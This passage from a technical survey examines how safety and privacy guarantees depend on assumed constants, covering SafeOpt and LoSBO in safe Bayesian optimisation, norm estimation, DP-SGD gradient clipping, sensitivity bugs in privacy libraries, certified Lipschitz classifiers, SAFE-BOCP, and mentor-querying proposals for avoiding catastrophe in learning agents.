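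The user picks δ freely, and it has little influence on β. For a kernel with k(x, x) = 1, noise with R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 3.72 after one trial. Making δ a hundred times smaller raises it to 4.80. Doubling R instead doubles it to 7.44, but a sensor's data sheet may give some idea of R. The norm bound B is added directly to β, so going from B = 10 to B = 20 increases β by 10.

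Most implementations have not used a formula of this kind. Older versions gave very wide bands or contained a quantity that is hard to compute, so programmers set β to a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that did otherwise. SafeOpt needs its bands to contain one fixed function at all settings and times at once. The intuition behind a β of 2, that two standard deviations cover about 95 per cent of a Gaussian distribution, applies only to one setting at one time, for a function drawn at random from the model. In the example above, the noise term alone is greater than 2, so the formula would give a larger β even for a function with a norm of zero.

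### Violations with a guessed norm

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the band without an optimiser. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and drew 10,000 data sets for each function, each with 100 noisy measurements at settings between 0 and 1. With β = 2, the function left the band at some setting between −2 and 2 in an average of 27 per cent of cases. The standard deviation was 39 percentage points, which suggests that the band nearly always failed for some functions and hardly ever for others. Far from the data, μ is close to 0 and σ is close to 1, so the band is about ±2 for every function, but a function with a norm of 10 can take values up to 10.

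They then ran SafeOpt on one of these functions. They set the threshold at the function's mean minus a fifth of its standard deviation, so part of the range was safe and part was not. The Lipschitz constant was 10 per cent above the steepest slope on a fine grid, so it was correct. Each of 10,000 runs started from a random safe setting. SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 runs with β = 2, and in 1,338 runs (the 13 per cent already mentioned) with the proper formula for β but an assumed norm of 2.5. With the true norm of 10, no runs tried an unsafe setting, although δ = 0.01 would have allowed about 100 to do so.

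A wider comparison covers 100 functions, with 10,000 runs of 20 trials on each. SafeOpt's worst-case figures match those from the single-function test. In the table, "final performance" is how far the function is above the threshold at the setting the algorithm considers best, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Algorithm | Violations, worst function | Violations, average | Runs that never started | Final performance |
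|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 28.62% | 3.95% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 13.38% | 0.86% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (true norm) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.90% |

In the row for B = 2.5, the violation rate averaged over all functions is 0.86 per cent, within the 1 per cent that δ allows. But the theorem's 1 per cent limit applies to each function separately, and one function has a rate of 13 per cent. Someone who checked the algorithm on a varied collection of test problems could miss this and conclude that 2.5 was good enough, while an engineer with only one machine may have the one with the 13 per cent rate.

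A correct norm is also not enough if the kernel is wrong, because the norm is defined relative to the kernel. SafeOpt again became unsafe when the assumed length scale (the distance over which the kernel treats settings as similar) was four times too large. The paper reports a violation rate of 12.57 per cent across all runs and 9.43 per cent for the worst function. The overall rate cannot exceed the worst function's rate, so at least one figure must be wrong, but both are far above 1 per cent.

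### When the assumed norm is too large

A huge B can prevent a run from starting, not just slow it, so the zeros in the table are a poor reason to choose one. Even with B set to the true norm, 30 per cent of runs never started, and setting B to twice the true norm raised that to 68 per cent.

In the single-trial example, σ at the starting setting is 0.0995 after one measurement. The half-width of the band there is then 0.20 for β = 2, 0.62 for B = 2.5, 1.37 for B = 10 and 2.36 for B = 20. If the estimate at the starting setting is 1 above the threshold, the lower edge of the band is above the threshold only in the first two cases. In the other two, SafeOpt cannot add any new settings.

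Repeating the measurement narrows the band, whose width is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of repeats. If the estimate stays at 1, the lower edge rises above the threshold on the second measurement for B = 10, on the sixth for B = 20 and on the 109th for B = 100. The number of trials needed at the start grows about as B², and each trial takes time and wears the machine. With B = 100, a limit of 20 trials, as in the comparison above, would be reached before the first step.

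Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, give an example in which SafeOpt could not certify any setting as safe when the assumed norm was five times too large. In another example, the true norm was 5. SafeOpt failed to find the optimum in the available rounds when the assumed bound B was 25, and it tried unsafe settings when B was 1.

It is also hard to say what "very large" would mean. For many kernels the norm acts like an energy that weights fast oscillations heavily, but that intuition is not enough to choose a number. Someone who enters 100 to be careful cannot tell whether it is excessive or still too small.

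Even the exact norm can make the optimiser too cautious, because it describes the function over its whole domain, including regions the optimiser will never enter. Tokmak and colleagues mention a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every step. The state shrinks towards zero when a = 0.9999 but grows without limit when a = 1.0001. A performance measure for such a system is smooth on the stable side and changes sharply just beyond it, and this sharp change dominates the norm. Tokmak and colleagues therefore compute separate norms on small cubes around the settings already tried.

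### Safety from a slope limit and a noise limit

LoSBO keeps SafeOpt's search and changes only the rule for the safe set, which uses the slope limit L and the error ceiling E in place of the band. The proof that this rule is safe takes one line. If a measurement y at setting x has the error ε, then f(x) = y − ε, and so every x' that the rule admits satisfies

f(x') ≥ f(x) − L·d(x, x') = y − ε − L·d(x, x') ≥ y − E − L·d(x, x') ≥ h.

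The starting settings are safe by assumption, and this inequality guarantees that every later setting is safe. It involves no failure probability, kernel or β. Each measurement certifies that all settings within a radius of (y − E − h)/L around x are safe. With h = 0, y = 1, E = 0.3 and L = 10, the radius is 0.07. Overstating L by a factor of 2 halves the radius, which predictably slows the search.

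Because β no longer affects safety, the tests could leave it at 2. LoSBO reached the highest final performance in the table, and almost every run got started. Its zero violations are less informative, because the proof already ruled out any violation. Both constants were right by construction, since the errors in the comparison never exceeded 0.01, E was 0.02, and L came from the function itself. The experiment gives some evidence about speed but doesn't test whether engineers can supply L and E.

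E was deliberately set to twice the largest error. If E equals the largest error, LoSBO may try a setting whose true value is exactly at the threshold, and measurement error can then push the reading below it. The setting is safe, but the operator sees an apparent violation and may trigger an emergency stop. Doubling E keeps every reading at or above the threshold but makes the balls smaller.

LoSBO also gives up SafeOpt's guarantee, which holds under conditions on the kernel, of eventually getting close to the best setting it can reach safely. The proof requires the model and the safe set to interact, and LoSBO separates them. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some pathological functions, though they found none in their experiments.

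LoSBO replaces the assumed bound on the norm with a Lipschitz constant and a noise ceiling. *PACSBO* objects that these two constants are usually unknown too, and Tokmak and colleagues add that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm.

The count is a little unfair to LoSBO. The original SafeOpt already asks for L, and for a noise parameter R as well. Compared with that version, LoSBO drops B and replaces R with the stricter E. The objection fits better against the popular variants of SafeOpt that do without L. Some of these limit how fast f can change by using the norm itself:

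|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖·d_k(x, x'), with d_k(x, x')² = k(x, x) + k(x', x') − 2k(x, x').

Choosing a valid norm bound B requires more knowledge of the function than choosing a valid Lipschitz bound L, because this inequality gives an L for any valid B. For the kernel in the experiments above, a norm of 10 implies a slope of at most about 71. A Lipschitz bound does not imply a norm bound, so many users who know an L could not give a B. The function |x|, for example, never has a slope steeper than 1, but its norm is infinite under many smooth kernels.

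*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests obtaining L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. That is plausible for a response that varies gently, but much less so near a stability limit. In the example with a = 0.9999 and a = 1.0001, performance collapses over a tiny change in the setting, exactly at the border of the safe region, and a slope bound taken from the stable side would certify unsafe settings. An interpretable constant can still be wrong, and measurements at safe settings will not reveal the error.

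The noise ceiling E is a milder problem. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so the user has to choose a cutoff. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that at least one of 20 readings is too high by more than E is about 2.7 per cent for E = 0.3 and about 0.06 per cent for E = 0.4. The guarantee then holds only with high probability, but the user can calculate that probability from the noise distribution, which they can examine in a bench test before any risky trial.

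On balance, replacing the assumption about the RKHS norm with one about slopes seems worthwhile, because a mechanical engineer can dispute a claim about slopes but not one about an RKHS norm. The new assumption is still unverifiable, so safety remains unprovable from data. For hard safety requirements, nothing in the statistics of the previous section suggests that any method could change this.

Like SafeOpt, LoSBO checks settings on a grid, which becomes unmanageable beyond about three dimensions. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, instead searches directly inside the certified balls and keeps the same proof of safety.

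### Estimating the norm from data

Conformal calibration drops the norm bound B and controls the rate of violations instead. The other main alternative to LoSBO is to keep B and estimate it. Measurements alone give only an underestimate, so each estimation method needs a further assumption, and its guarantee is about as reliable as that assumption.

*PACSBO* starts with a neural network that predicts the unknown function's norm from that of the current estimate μ and the density of the trials. This prediction has no guarantee, so to obtain one, the algorithm generates thousands of random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise. Each is a finite sum of kernel functions, Σ α_s·k(·, x_s). A first group of terms makes it fit the data, and the others have random centres x_s and random coefficients between −ᾱ and ᾱ. The norm of such a sum is easy to compute exactly, as the square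 root of Σ Σ α_s·α_t·k(x_s, x_t). The algorithm accepts a value of B if it is at least the average norm of the random functions plus a margin for sampling error.

With 5,000 random functions and a failure probability of 10 per cent, the margin is only 1.7 per cent of the range of norms the random functions can have. The guarantee therefore depends almost entirely on the remaining assumption, that the random functions have on average at least as large a norm as the true function. In three toy cases with a true norm of 1, the procedure gave a B of 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50, so the bound was conservative at first and tightened with more data. But this conservatism comes from ᾱ and the number of terms, which the user chooses. The paper concedes that the assumption can fail when the true norm is very large, the measurements are few and ᾱ is too small, which is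 exactly when a user would want protection. Its theorem also covers only the estimate of the norm, and it leaves a proof that the resulting optimiser is safe to future work.

Tokmak and colleagues supply that proof under a different assumption, which is that, given the data so far, the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The true norm is therefore unlikely to exceed nearly all the others. With 1,000 random functions, as in their experiments, the algorithm can discard nearly 80 of the largest norms and take the next one as B. With 99 per cent confidence over the draw of the random functions, B is large enough with probability at least 90 per cent. Combined with a band that holds with probability 99 per cent, this gives a safety guarantee of 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1 per cent. A failure rate of up to 11 per cent is too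 high for a hospital or an aircraft maker, but the user can ask for more certainty and accept a larger B.

The guarantee also uses a different kind of probability. SafeOpt's 99 per cent is a probability over the noise and holds for every function with a norm below B, whereas the 90 per cent is over the draw of the function. The 90 per cent guarantee would suit a manufacturer who tunes many machines whose response functions vary like the random ones. It gives little assurance about a single unusual machine, just as one function was at 13 per cent even though the average was 0.86 per cent.

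The paper acknowledges that in SafeOpt's setting the true function is fixed, nobody can sample from the process that produced it, and generating random functions amounts to placing a prior on it. In a test on 200 functions, the method underestimated the norm twice, well within the permitted 10 per cent. But those functions were also finite sums with random centres and coefficients, so the test checks the calculation more than the assumption. Better evidence comes from practical tests, in which the localised version of the algorithm stayed safe on six simulated control tasks and tuned a real inverted pendulum in 30 trials without a failure.

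A third approach gets much closer to the true norm, but in a much easier setting. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* assumes that the user can safely evaluate the function at any point without noise. These assumptions fit a controller that is too slow to run in real time and that an engineer wants to replace with a fast approximation, because evaluating the controller is only a computation and puts no machine at risk.

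The method computes the smoothest function through the values on a grid, then refines the grid and repeats. The norms of these functions rise towards the true norm. If the true function is somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, the remaining gap in the squared norm shrinks at least as fast as a power of the grid spacing h. The first algorithm fits the curve c − c'·h^b to the squared norms and returns √c, where c is the curve's value at zero spacing. The second aims for an upper bound by estimating how quickly successive increases shrink and adding up all those still to come.

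For sin(2πx) and one common kernel, the two algorithms return 21.190 and 21.288, and the true norm is 21.192. The paper states that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound where the true norm was known, but its results contain an exception among the 16 cases with a finite known norm. For the same sine function and a rougher kernel, the second algorithm returns 4.49873, and the norm is 4.49880. A margin of 0.1% would cover this gap, but the output is still an extrapolation. The convergence theorem describes what happens as the grid becomes infinitely fine, and the paper calls the algorithms "to some extent heuristic" for finitely many points.

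In an application to a chemical reactor's controller, the estimated norm was about 46, and the resulting error bound held at every point of a fine check grid. These results do not yet carry over to safe exploration, because the one-dimensional tests used up to 513 noise-free evaluations spread over the whole range, whereas SafeOpt typically has a few dozen noisy trials and is not allowed to enter the unsafe part. According to the May 2026 paper, no general solution exists so far.

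### Recent methods that take the norm as known

Much current work still assumes a known norm bound. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, keep a system such as a quadcopter inside a safe region while learning how it moves. When the model is too uncertain to certify any control input, their algorithm applies the input with the most favourable upper confidence bound, takes a measurement and checks again. The theorem guarantees that certification becomes possible before the system leaves the safe region, provided that measurements come fast enough and a norm bound is known for every component of the dynamics. The bound affects β², which helps determine how many measurements the algorithm may need and therefore how fast the sensor must be. An engineer who understates the norm could buy a sensor that is too slow and still believe that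 the theorem applies.

In reinforcement learning, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list a known norm bound B among assumptions that they call standard in the field. B limits the difference between the real dynamics and a prior model such as a simulator, so it at least has a practical meaning. Their algorithm draws many random versions of the dynamics and accepts a policy only if it is safe in all of them. The guarantee requires at least one version to be close to the real dynamics, and the number of versions needed for this grows roughly as exp(n·B²/2), where n is the number of state variables. Raising B from 1 to 3 multiplies that number by about 55 for one state variable and by nearly 9 million for four. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical number can be large and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.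 Their experiments therefore support the method but do not test the guarantee, which was also true of SafeOpt's successes with β = 2.

In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) drop the assumption that the noise is sub-Gaussian with a known R, but they still take the RKHS norm as a known input. Their algorithm handles heavy-tailed noise and noise that varies with the setting, as long as the user can sample from its distribution. It bounds each measurement error by the largest value in a batch of samples, then builds β from those bounds and the RKHS norm. A year earlier, however, the same three researchers had written *PACSBO* because they considered it highly unrealistic to assume that the norm is known.

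## Guarantees that enforce a constant instead of assuming it

Safe exploration relies on an assumed bound on the unknown function's norm or slope because the machine determines that function, and the choice of algorithm can't change it. Other guarantees depend on quantities that the algorithm produces, such as the length of its updates. A designer can cap such a quantity in the code and base the proof on the cap instead of a guess about the data.

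### Clipping each example's influence

Privacy is the main case. A model trained on medical records should not reveal whether a particular patient's record was among them. *Differential privacy* turns this into a condition on a randomised training procedure M. For any two data sets d and d′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε·Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε is small, every output is almost equally likely with and without the record. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions.

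The usual way to meet this condition is to add random noise in proportion to the *sensitivity*, which is the most that one record can change the result. In a training step, the result is a sum of gradients, one for each example, and nobody knows in advance how long a neural network's gradients can get. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, therefore impose a limit. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, replaces each example's gradient g with

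g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).

The algorithm shrinks any gradient longer than C to length C, then sums the gradients. Removing one example therefore changes the sum by at most C, whatever the data or the network. The algorithm then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum.

Suppose a model has a single weight and four examples have gradients of 0.5, 2, 3 and 40. Clipping them at C = 1 gives 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. For one step with ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard formula σ = √(2·ln(1.25/δ))/ε gives noise with a standard deviation of 9.7. An attacker who knows the other three examples must detect a shift of 1 under that noise to tell whether the fourth was present. If presence and absence are equally likely beforehand, the attacker's best guess is right 52 per cent of the time. If the designer had only assumed that gradients never exceed 1, the noise would be the same, but the fourth example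 would shift the sum by 40 and the best guess would be right 98 per cent of the time.

The noise grows in proportion to C, so the largest possible shift is always 1/σ of the noise's standard deviation, and the privacy guarantee does not depend on C. Abadi and colleagues show this for whole training runs. With σ = 4, 10,000 steps, a random 1 per cent of the data in each step and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 1.26 for any C.

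A poor choice of C does reduce accuracy. If C is too small, clipping distorts the average gradient. For example, three gradients of −1 and one of 5 average 0.5, but clipping them at 1 changes the average to −0.5, so the training step goes in the wrong direction. If C is too large, the added noise is much larger than the gradients. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) splits the error of each step into the parts due to clipping and noise, and finds that the best C depends on the noise level and the spread of gradient lengths.

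The effect of C on performance varies between studies. In *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026), accuracy stayed between 94.1 and 94.8 per cent as C went from 0.25 to 2. In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026), doubling and quadrupling C from its starting value made privately trained policies substantially worse. *DC-SGD* (2025) sets C during training from the distribution of gradient lengths. Those lengths come from the private data, so estimating their distribution requires separate noise.

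Even with a well-chosen C, the noise makes a model perform worse. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained with clipping and noise from the start, with ε of at most 2. It scored 11 per cent on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 40 per cent for a non-private model of similar size. Overall, it performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. But the researchers detected no memorisation when they gave it the openings of about a million training passages. It did not reproduce the continuation of any of them, even approximately.

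### An assumed sensitivity that was wrong

Capping each record does not guarantee privacy if a later step of the proof makes a false assumption. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in software from Google, IBM, the open-source project OpenDP and others. These libraries compute private sums by forcing every record into a range from L to U, adding up the records and then adding noise. If the number of records is fixed, replacing one should change the total by at most U − L. This bound holds in exact arithmetic but can fail on computers, which store numbers with a limited number of digits.

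One cause of error is overflow. An 8-bit counter holds numbers up to 255 and then returns to 0. If the records add up to 255 and one of them grows by 1, the computed total drops to 0, so a change of 1 in a record changes the total by 255. Larger integer types do the same at larger totals.

Rounding has a similar effect. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has a running total of 1,000. Adding 4.9 gives 1,004.9, which rounds to 1,000, but adding 5.1 gives 1,005.1, which rounds to 1,010. If all records lie between 4.9 and 5.1, the assumed sensitivity is 0.2, but the true value is at least 10. With the number formats that real libraries use, Casacuberta and colleagues constructed data sets of n records for which the true sensitivity was n − 1 times the assumed one.

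Even the order of the records can change their sum. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. If a list contains about 8 million twos and 17 million ones, summing the twos first therefore gives half the total that summing the ones first does.

If a library understates the sensitivity by a factor of c, it adds too little noise, and the privacy loss is cε instead of ε. A tenfold error turns ε = 0.5 into 5, which raises the permitted ratio between probabilities from 1.6 to 148. In one experiment with a stated ε of 0.5, Casacuberta and colleagues told two data sets apart in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. If the guarantee had held, no test could have had an expected accuracy above about 62 per cent. The data sets were artificial, but some systems let outsiders write their own queries, and an attacker can write one that puts real records into the required form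 and reveals one person's sensitive yes-or-no answer.

Some proposed repairs enforce what the original proof assumed. A library can block the computation unless the number of records times the largest permitted value fits in the integer type. It can also convert decimals to integers and add the noise before converting back. Other repairs keep floating-point sums but add more noise, based on a proven limit on the rounding error. All the maintainers indicated that they were working on the problem. The four researchers belong to the OpenDP team and found the flaw while writing proofs for its library, which they then began to update.

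Similar errors still occur. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) presents an audit that runs library code on neighbouring data sets and checks whether the results differ by more than the recorded sensitivity. It found an understated sensitivity in the regression code of IBM's Diffprivlib. In a tool that generates synthetic data, two steps could each use the full ε while the system counted only one, so the true loss was 2ε. Passing such an audit does not prove that the recorded sensitivity is large enough, for the same reason that measurements give only a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant.

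### Lipschitz constants by construction and by sampling

Classifiers offer the same choice between enforcing a constant and estimating it. An image classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Changes too small to see can alter its choice. If the vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L, the gap between the top two scores shrinks by at most √2·L for each unit of change in the image. The choice therefore cannot change within a radius of

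(highest score − second-highest score)/(√2·L).

The user knows all the network's weights, so L is not hidden in the way a machine's response is. But computing L exactly is NP-hard, as *LiST* (2026) notes, and so impractical for large networks. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound, but it is often too loose to be useful. If each of 20 layers can double a change, the bound is about a million, and a score gap of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.000007.

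*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) proposed estimating a local constant instead. Its method, CLEVER, samples batches of random points near the image, measures the size of the gradient of the score gap at each point, and records the largest value in each batch. It then fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima and divides the score gap by the distribution's estimated upper limit, which replaces L.

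Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a staircase function that rounds each input value to one of 255 levels before it reaches a fragile network. The staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the sampled gradients are zero and CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust, although it is about as fragile as before. CLEVER's theory excludes functions with jumps, but replacing each jump with a very steep ramp satisfies the theory's assumptions, and nearly all samples still miss the ramps. Rounding inside an ordinary network can have the same effect without any warning to the user.

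In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded with a version that replaces such a step with a smooth function when it computes gradients. This works if the user knows where the problem is. Goodfellow had already accepted that an informed user might get reasonable estimates, and his objection about silent failures remains.

A network can instead be built so that L is at most 1. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's largest singular value is the most it can multiply a vector's length by. Dividing the matrix by that value gives the layer a constant of 1. Keeping the matrix orthogonal does the same, because an orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths. The whole network then cannot enlarge a change to its input, because none of its layers can.

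*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of network on one small photograph. An ordinary network had a score gap of 10.2, but the gap vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a score gap of only about 0.34, calculated from the formula, but a certified radius of about 0.24. A large score gap is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless L is known.

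An enforced constant also depends on correct code. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) examines a published certifier that computes L from the weights. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary network and doubled those in the next, which barely affects its behaviour. A bug then made the computed constants far too small. The certifier reported that 98.42 per cent of 10,000 handwritten digits were correctly classified and robust up to a radius of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found changes within that radius that caused misclassification for 8,682 of them.

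The usual algorithm for finding the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early understates L and overstates the certified radius. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that computes an upper bound and proved its code correct with a program verifier, although the proof leaves out some rounding issues.

### Certified training in 2026

Certified networks used to be small, and enlarging them soon stopped helping. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to 2 billion parameters by keeping the weight matrices close to orthogonal throughout training. The table gives its best results. Certified accuracy counts only the images that the network classifies correctly and certifies up to the stated radius.

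| Data set | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, network trained for a larger radius | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The earlier network in their comparison certified 14.2 per cent of ImageNet at a radius of 1, so progress has been considerable. Certified networks are still much less accurate than ordinary ones, which classify well over 80 per cent of ImageNet correctly. The radii are also small. For a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.14 corresponds to changing all 3,072 colour values by about two-thirds of one brightness level out of 255.

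LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic and restores exact orthogonality only once per pass through the data, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, its constant is only as reliable as the arithmetic of the whole system. They also know of no certificates at comparable radii for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer's attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so no single L limits how fast the output can change.

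### Adjusting caution after each violation

In safe Bayesian optimisation, the designer cannot cap the unknown function, but can control how cautiously the program responds to what it observes. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* uses this in an algorithm called SAFE-BOCP. It keeps SafeOpt's band around the estimate but does not compute the factor β from a norm bound. Instead, it keeps a running score D and updates it after each trial:

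D ← D + η·(v − a).

Here v is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 if it was safe, η is the update rate, and a is an internal target slightly below the violation rate α that the user allows. A higher D increases β, which makes the program more cautious. Once D reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the program may use only the settings known to be safe at the start.

The proof is short. Only an unsafe trial can raise D, and none can occur while D is 1 or more. D therefore never exceeds 1 + η(1 − a). If D starts at 0, it equals η times the number of violations minus a·T after T trials, so

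violations ≤ a·T + (1 − a) + 1/η.

The program sets a so that the right-hand side equals α·T. For 50 trials with α = 0.1 and η = 2, a is about 0.071 and at most five trials are unsafe. An unsafe trial at D = 0 raises D to 1.86 and restricts the next seven trials to the starting settings. The argument uses no norm, kernel or Lipschitz constant.

In a test with the wrong kernel, SafeOpt's violation rate stayed above 30 per cent for a long stretch of its 50 trials. SAFE-BOCP, with an allowed rate of 30 per cent, stayed below that limit throughout and reached 97.5 per cent of the best possible performance by trial 20.

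When SafeOpt's assumptions hold, its guarantee is much stronger than this one. With a failure probability of 1 per cent, at most about one SafeOpt run in 100 should include an unsafe trial, while SAFE-BOCP's guarantee allows up to five unsafe trials in every run. In this example, the update rule spaces them out, with no more than two in the first ten trials, but nothing limits how bad each one is. When D is 0 or below, β is 0, so the program uses its estimate without any margin. A program that picked settings at random until its fifth violation, and then returned to a safe starting setting, would also stay within the limit of five. Unlike that program, SAFE-BOCP spaces out its violations and searches for better settings, but the theorem does not cover how good those settings are.

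A smaller α does not close the gap. Over 50 trials, any rate below 2 per cent allows no violations, but a violation is the program's only evidence that its choices were too risky. A positive rate is acceptable for the paper's film recommender, where "unsafe" means that a user rates a film below 4 out of 5, but not for a robot that the first violation could destroy.

The method still needs at least one safe setting to start from and feedback on whether each trial was safe. If measurements are noisy, the user must also supply a limit on how often large errors occur, or samples for estimating one. The method then counts a trial as safe only if the reading clears the threshold by a margin. For 25 trials, Gaussian noise and 90 per cent confidence, this margin is about 2.6 standard deviations.

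### Constants that belong to the world

An algorithm can enforce a limit only on something it controls. DP-SGD controls how much each training example contributes, but not how many examples contain the same person's data. VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and treats repeated sequences as separate. Its training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. By the standard rule for groups of records, the guarantee for seven copies of a sequence has ε = 14 instead of 2, and the permitted ratio between probabilities rises from about 7 to 1.2 million. A person whose details appear in many documents may have even less protection. Calculating that person's guarantee requires knowing how often the details occur, and clipping does not provide that number.

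A certified classifier has a similar limit. Its certificate guarantees that small changes to the image won't change the answer, but the answer may be wrong throughout the certified radius. Correctness depends on what the image shows, and the network's designer cannot build that into the weights.

LoSBO's constant L describes the machine, so the algorithm cannot enforce it either. If an engineer trained a network with L = 1 on the machine's data, the network would fail to represent any steeper drop in performance. Clipping a model's predictions likewise limits the loss recorded for a wrong prediction, but not the damage if someone acts on it. Sometimes the engineer can change the machine instead, for example by installing a governor that caps a motor's speed whatever the software does, as long as the governor works.

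## Constants inside proposals for safe AI agents

An agent that drives a car or treats patients will meet situations that nobody anticipated, and some of its mistakes will be permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. In one world, action a earns a reward of 1 every round, while action b puts the agent permanently in a state with no reward, which theorists call a *trap*. In a second world, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't safely try either action, so every algorithm does very badly in at least one of the worlds.

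Proposals for avoiding traps therefore draw on outside knowledge. It may come from a human who answers questions, a prior over possible worlds, a record of ordinary behaviour, or a policy that is known to be safe. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

### Asking about unfamiliar inputs

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the agent a mentor. In each round, the agent sees an input x, which describes the situation in n numbers. It then either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates an action. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of the payoffs. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's, on the same inputs. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life it can see only whether a catastrophe happened,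 not how likely it was.

Regret of order √T would be far too high here, since a single catastrophe ends the run. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds with a query to shrink to zero as the horizon T grows.

The agent can learn from the mentor's answers only if they carry over to similar situations. The paper calls this assumption *local generalisation*. If π is the mentor's policy and μ the payoff, there must be a constant L such that

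|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖.

Copying what the mentor did at x′ therefore adds at most L times the distance to the risk at x.

The algorithm uses Hedge, a standard method for combining advice, which keeps a weight for each policy on a finite list and draws a policy at random according to the weights. With a small probability p, the agent asks the mentor and reduces the weights of the policies that disagree. Otherwise, it compares the current input with stored inputs on which the mentor took the proposed action. The agent acts if the nearest one is within a threshold distance r, and asks for help if it is further away.

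Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the threshold limits the added risk of each one to L·r. With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the theorem's settings are p = 0.1 and r = 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes that each add at most 0.0001·L to the risk, so together they add at most about 0.01·L. In n dimensions, the regret shrinks as L·T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table shows these rates for a million rounds with L = 1.

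| Dimension n | Threshold r | Mistakes | Added chance of catastrophe | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 16 | 0.06 | 251,000 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

The algorithm doesn't use L, but L multiplies the bound. In one dimension, the bound on the added chance of catastrophe is 0.01 if L is 1, but if L is 100 it is 1, which guarantees nothing. The agent behaves identically in both cases. The bound also contains a constant for how strongly the inputs may cluster, which the algorithm doesn't use either. These figures omit logarithmic factors that would multiply them by 14 or more, so the theorem describes a trend but doesn't guarantee safety for a run of this length.

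### The mentor's policy class

Hedge needs a list of policies, so the user must supply a class that contains the mentor's policy. The class may be infinite if it has a finite *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible pattern of answers. If an opponent can choose the inputs without restriction, the class must meet the stricter requirement of a finite *Littlestone dimension*.

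Plaut and colleagues prove that some such restriction is necessary. Suppose a run lasts a million rounds, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a risk that rises to 0.00005 in the middle and averages 0.000025. The mentor knows the safe action in every section and never fails. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the answer in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in about 90 per cent of rounds, and about half of those guesses are wrong. The agent therefore takes about 450,000 small risks, and its chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000.

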